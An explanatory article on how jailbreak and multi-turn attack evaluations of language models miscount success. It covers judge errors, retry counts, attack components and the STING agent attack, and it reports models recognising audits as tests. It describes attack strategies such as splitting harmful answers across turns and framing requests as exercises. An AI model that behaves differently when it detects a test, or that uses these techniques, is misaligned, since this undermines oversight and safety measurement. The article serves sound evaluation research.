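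Those results are for the direct predecessors of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Closely related versions may not resist attacks equally well, as the changes between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 suggest.

### One model with different safeguards

A test result also depends on which safeguards were active. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A jailbreak that fails on Fable might work on Mythos, which is available only to approved organisations.

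SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, asked several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra for help with evading biological screening. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version without OpenAI's external filters rarely refused, while the versions with all the public product's safeguards refused throughout.

SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and received updated versions a week later. The new version without filters refused every request in the test. However, a perfect score on the test that revealed the problem doesn't show that the model would refuse other harmful requests, or the same ones spread over several turns. The test also covered only biology, so it didn't measure how the model handles malicious code.

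### Models that recognise a test

Developers' tests may also misrepresent how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, a judge model found signs that the audited model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

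These audits did not test jailbreaks, where recognising a test could make a model either more or less likely to refuse. If it refuses more often than it would with a real attacker, it will look safer than it is. But it might comply more readily if nobody appears to be at risk. Attackers already exploit something similar when they present a real target as a hacking competition or tell Claude that an espionage campaign is a defensive exercise.

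## How safety tests miscount success and failure

A test can get the success rate wrong even if the model behaves as it would with a real attacker. In the experiments with adaptive attackers, Crescendo's success rate against GPT-4o was 28% if only full successes count and 73% if partial successes count too. Multi-turn attacks produce many partial successes. They also give the judge more replies to misread and the attacker more chances to try again.

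### Where full success begins

Wang and colleagues, who ran those experiments, compared their judge's labels (the judge was GPT-5.2) with human labels on 140 replies and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Like Fleiss' kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, but it compares only two judges and calculates chance agreement from how often each judge uses each label.

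Two people labelled the same 50 replies, and their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.56 for "full success". If each person had called 30% of the replies full successes, they would have agreed on 58% by chance, and a kappa of 0.56 would mean they actually agreed on about 82%. No automated judge could have matched both people on the other 18% or so.

GPT-5.2 labeled too many replies as full successes. Of the 50 replies in the sample that it gave this label, human labelers agreed on only 29, a precision of 0.58. It missed about two of the 31 replies that people considered full successes, a recall of 0.94. The precision should also hold outside the sample, because the team chose replies according to the judge's verdict. The recall may be lower in the full data, because any missed successes would be among the replies that the judge called partial answers or refusals, and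 the sample had relatively few of those.

If the same share of Crescendo's full successes against GPT-4o were mistakes, its full-success rate would be about 16% instead of 28%. This correction is rough because the precision is an average over several attacks and models. A mistaken verdict of full success also ended the run, so some of those attacks might have succeeded if they had continued.

After adjusting for how often each verdict occurred, Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.2, the judge, was right about whether a reply was a full success 98% of the time. Its accuracy can be this high with a precision of 0.58 because most replies are clearly not full successes, and correctly rejecting them counts toward accuracy. A judge that never found a full success would also have high accuracy.

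GPT-4o would have been an even more lenient judge. On a separate sample of 190 replies, GPT-4o rated 12.1% as full successes, compared with 4.7% for GPT-5.2. The replies GPT-4o rated as full successes included all those that GPT-5.2 did.

Wang and colleagues prefer the looser rate (73%) for overall comparisons because it doesn't change when a reply is relabeled from "full" to "partial" or the reverse. But it does depend on separating partial answers from refusals, and GPT-5.2 agreed with people no better on that distinction (a kappa of 0.57) than on full success (0.61).

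### Why a second judge agreed less on conversations

The team also compared GPT-5.2 with WildGuard, a small open model that other researchers had trained to detect harmful replies. On 1,175 replies to direct requests, the two agreed 98.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. On 290 replies from multi-turn attacks, they agreed 62.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.28.

WildGuard called 59% of the multi-turn replies harmful, while GPT-5.2 called 35% full successes. Two judges with those rates would agree by chance on

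0.59 × 0.35 + 0.41 × 0.65 = 47.3%

of replies, so kappa is (0.621 − 0.473) ÷ (1 − 0.473) = 0.28.

WildGuard counts partial answers as harmful, which explains the judges' lower agreement on multi-turn attacks better than the idea that multi-turn replies confuse them. When the team also counted GPT-5.2's partial successes, kappa was nearly the same for direct requests (0.56) and multi-turn attacks (0.53). The difference in definitions seldom matters for direct requests because they rarely produce partial answers, but it matters more for Crescendo, which produces many.

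### Harm spread over several replies

The judge, GPT-5.2, read one reply at a time. If a target model splits a harmful answer across three replies, a judge that works this way may record three partial successes and no full one, even though the attacker now has the whole answer. If each part looks harmless on its own, the judge may record no success at all.

None of the checks on GPT-5.2 could detect this error, because WildGuard and the people who labelled the sample also read one reply at a time. The recall of 0.94 therefore shows that GPT-5.2 found most of the harm visible in a single reply, but not how well it found harm that a single reply doesn't reveal.

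A judge that reads only one reply can also overcount successful attacks, because the reply may repeat dangerous details that the attacker supplied earlier, with little added by the target. Zhang and colleagues' *MT-JailBench* allows the judge to score either the latest reply or the whole conversation. A judge that reads the whole conversation can find harm that builds up over several turns, but it has to work out which details came from the attacker and which from the target. To measure how much this choice matters, researchers would need people to label whole conversations, and then compare the two kinds of judge against those labels.

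### When the judge's mistakes differ between models

A judge's mistakes would do less damage to comparisons if they affected every model equally. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the rate that a test will report on average:

reported rate = *t* · *α* + *f* · (1 − *α*)

where *α* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes.

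Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models. On the first model's replies, the judge correctly labels 90% of successes but counts 30% of failures as successes. On the second's, it correctly labels 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but the reported success rates are 60% and 46%, so the second model looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on its replies.

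Changing the judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, in which an attack's measured success rate was 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% against Claude Haiku with a judge based on fixed rules, but 36% and 64%, respectively, with a language model as the judge.

A judge's mistakes also accumulate, because every extra turn or retry is another chance to record a false success. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed replies as successes, and its mistakes are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed 18% of the time after ten replies and 87% of the time after a hundred.

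In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that an automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. They judged only 1,437 of them, or 22%, to be harmful. The replies came from five attacks on four open models, including one attack that tried up to 10,000 versions of a request. False alarms especially inflated the measured success of the attack with the most tries.

The same study tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these replies, and on average they did only slightly better than a coin flip. But one judge had already marked every reply in the selection as a success, rightly or wrongly, so the selection left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, and the coin-flip result applies to difficult cases. To correct a reported success rate, it is more useful to multiply it by the precision of the judge that produced it, as in the rough correction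 from 28% to 16%.

### Counting tries

Comparing an attack that gets one try with an attack that gets ten is unfair, even if the judge makes no errors. In Wang and colleagues' tests, direct requests fully succeeded 3.1% of the time. Ten independent tries at that rate would have a 1 − 0.969¹⁰, or about 27%, chance of at least one success. Repeating the request would therefore be enough to raise the success rate about ninefold.

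The 27% is an illustration, not an estimate for any attack, because it assumes that every goal is equally difficult. At the other extreme, an attack might succeed on every try for 3.1% of goals and never for the rest, so its success rate would be 3.1% after one try or ten. If repeated tries at the same goal are independent, any mixture of easy and hard goals with the same one-try average gives a ten-try success rate between 3.1% and 27%.

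Real attempts at the same request aren't independent. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of attack on the same 176 requests in seven languages. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 44% to 53% of the requests, depending on the language. If the results in different languages had been independent, it would have succeeded on about 99% of the requests in at least one language. The actual figure was 77%, because requests that failed in one language tended to fail in the others too.

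An attack can have a higher success rate simply because it gets more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, in which a new single-turn attack succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. The new attack could be scored on the best of 392 replies, while the older one got only one reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show which attack is better.

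They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study of the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on that model, and many of the others were below 60%. The two tests used different judges, and some of the requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, weren't really harmful. But if an attack does no better than repeated plain requests, there is no evidence that its cleverness adds anything, so a test that allows many tries should include those requests as a baseline.

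The average success rate for one try can also hide how vulnerable a model is to repeated tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues made Llama 2's replies more random, the average for one try mostly stayed near 20%, but the success rate for the best of 49 tries rose. Some easy requests became harder, while others that had almost never succeeded now succeeded occasionally, which is enough when an attacker has 49 tries.

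### What part of an attack does the work

Each multi-turn attack usually comes with its own judge, retry limit and way of writing messages, so any of these could explain why one attack beats another. Zhang and colleagues built *MT-JailBench* to separate the effects of these components.

They tested five attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench. They first ran each attack with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then ran all five under the same limits of at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. They also rescored the results under a stricter rule that required three judges to agree that an attack had succeeded. The table gives the success rates against GPT-4o.

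| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| FootInTheDoor | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

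Crescendo went from fourth place to first. It was also first on two Llama models, but X-Teaming came first on GPT-5, with 25.2% against Crescendo's 18.3%. ActorBreaker lost more from the smaller budget than from the stricter scoring, probably because it relies on switching to a new approach when one fails. Nearly all of FootInTheDoor's fall came from the stricter scoring. Crescendo did five points better with the smaller budget, a difference of about eight requests. This is probably due to chance, and it gives some idea of how much these figures vary between runs.

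Requiring three judges to agree can only lower a success rate, and Zhang and colleagues didn't check the verdicts against human labels. The stricter rule may also be unfair to FootInTheDoor. An attack normally stops once its own judge reports success, so an attack with a lenient judge may stop before it gets a reply that a strict judge would count as a success. If its own judge had been stricter, FootInTheDoor might have continued and done better than 17.6%.

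Keeping the budget and the judges fixed, the team then replaced Crescendo's method of writing messages, its way of rewording failed messages and its control policy, which decides whether to continue, retry, start again or stop. The method of writing messages made the most difference, and the other two had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks that write each message in response to the conversation so far, had the best results. This fits the large change in Crescendo's success when DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o as the attacking model.

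These replacements all started from Crescendo, which put message-writing methods designed for a different control policy at a disadvantage. The experiment is better evidence that Crescendo's parts work well together than that message writing always matters most.

Zhang and colleagues also compared X-Teaming's prepared list of different strategies with repeated random runs of Crescendo's single strategy. With enough runs, both reached about the same success rate. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to varied strategies may therefore come from more tries.

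The division into turns is also part of how a harmful request is presented. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *M2S* that multi-turn jailbreaks written by people often still worked after each conversation was condensed into a single prompt.

### How long a model holds out

An attack can have the same success rate against two models even if it works immediately on one and only after a long search on the other. STING, a system that Talokar and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measures this difference in agents that have tools. One model plans how to divide a harmful task into phases, another conducts the conversation, and two judges check each reply for refusals and completed phases. If a plan doesn't succeed within ten turns, the attacker tries a new one, up to ten plans in all. An attack succeeds when the agent completes every phase of one plan.

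Let *S* be the number of the first plan that works. The discovery curve is

*D*(*s*) = the probability that *S* ≤ *s*,

or the share of requests that the attacker has broken after *s* plans. Talokar and colleagues summarise the curve by adding up its values:

RMJD = *D*(1) + *D*(2) + … + *D*(10)

RMJD stands for "restricted mean jailbreak discovery", and a higher value means that the model complies more often or sooner. Suppose attacks succeed on half of the requests for each of two models, so both have a 50% success rate. If the successful attacks on one model always work at the first plan, its RMJD is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If those on the other model work only at the tenth plan, its RMJD is 0.5.

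The table shows the results in English. The first three columns give the AgentHarm score, the percentage of checks that the agent passed, such as whether it used the right tools in the right order. The last column gives the share of requests on which the agent completed a whole plan.

| Model | One direct request | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans | Completed a plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
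| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 29% |

The models ranked in the same order on the discovery curves however many plans the attacker could try. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score for direct requests but the third highest under STING, so a test with direct requests alone would have ranked the models differently.

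Talokar and colleagues conclude that multi-turn attacks draw much more harmful help from models than single requests do. However, the STING score is the highest from up to ten plans, while the direct request was made only once. Gemini 3 Flash's gain was five points, with a margin of error about as large, so the extra tries could easily explain the whole gain. They seem less likely to explain the doubling for Qwen3-Next, since going from five plans to ten added only five points. Giving the attacker ten differently worded single requests would make the comparison fair.

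The choice of attack mattered even more. X-Teaming, which did well against chat models in *MT-JailBench*, scored lower than a single direct request on every model, and only 2.2 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was designed for chat, where a harmful reply counts as success, and probably doesn't push an agent to use its tools. A tester who had tried only X-Teaming would have concluded that Claude almost never helps with harmful tasks.

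"Time" in this analysis means the number of plans, regardless of their length. A plan may take three turns or ten, and each turn may involve many agent steps. How quickly a model is jailbroken also depends on which model writes the plans. With a weaker planner, Qwen3-Next's average score over three languages fell from 69.7 to 58.8, although Qwen3-Next hadn't changed. Using weaker models to carry on the conversation and as judges made little difference.

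The same approach can show whether a condition, such as the language used, makes each plan more likely to work. The hazard is the chance that the next plan works, given that all the earlier ones have failed. Talokar and colleagues compared the hazard for the same requests in English and six other languages. Relative to English, it was higher for Gemini 3 Flash in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, lower for Qwen3-Next in Hindi and Telugu, and not clearly different for GPT-5.1 in any language. Unlike in earlier studies of chat models, attackers gained no consistent advantage from using languages with less training data.

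If every plan had the same independent chance *p* of working, the hazard would stay constant and the discovery curve would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ˢ. In practice, the easy requests tend to succeed first, and the hazard falls because the remaining ones are harder. The hazard can also change during a conversation. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) found such a change in the risk that a model starts giving inconsistent answers. Extrapolating from ten tries to a thousand is therefore unreliable.

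STING's judges were much more accurate than GPT-5.2 was at identifying full success. Measured against human labels, the judge for completed phases had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.94. Checking whether an agent has carried out a particular step is easier than deciding whether a reply is harmful enough.

Completing every phase of a plan isn't always the same as doing the harm. When requests included the names of useful tools, GPT-5.1 completed fewer plans (39% instead of 50%), but its AgentHarm score rose from 31 to 37. Both changes are within the margin of error. However, Talokar and colleagues found that the two measures can differ because agents sometimes completed a phase from memory without using a tool.

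### What a report should state

Most of these problems are easy to correct for if researchers publish enough detail. An adequate description of the Crescendo test against GPT-4o would read roughly as follows. GPT-4o wrote text attacks for 200 goals, with up to ten turns and three withdrawn messages per goal. GPT-5.2 judged each reply without seeing the earlier turns, and people agreed with 58% of its full-success verdicts across all the attacks. Crescendo fully succeeded on 28% of goals and at least partly on 73%, compared with 3.0% and 3.5% for a direct request sent once.

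Wang and colleagues publish all of this. A reader would still want to know how often ten direct requests would have worked, and how accurate the judge was for this attack on this model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack, and checking that every request in the test set is one a model should refuse.

A report should also count the cases it leaves out. Wang and colleagues excluded 38 of 6,900 multi-turn runs (0.55%) because a content filter had stopped the judge from reading the reply and no other label was available. Those runs were concentrated in the most extreme categories of harm, where a few missing cases matter most.

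Tests that use images should include a version that gives the same information in text. Reports of agent tests should give the number of steps as well as turns, whether the code ran, and how much harm occurs on the same task without an attacker. Any test of a defence needs to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Researchers should also publish the result of every try on every goal, including the failures. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the records from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. With complete records, anyone can recalculate the success rate for fewer tries or a stricter judge.
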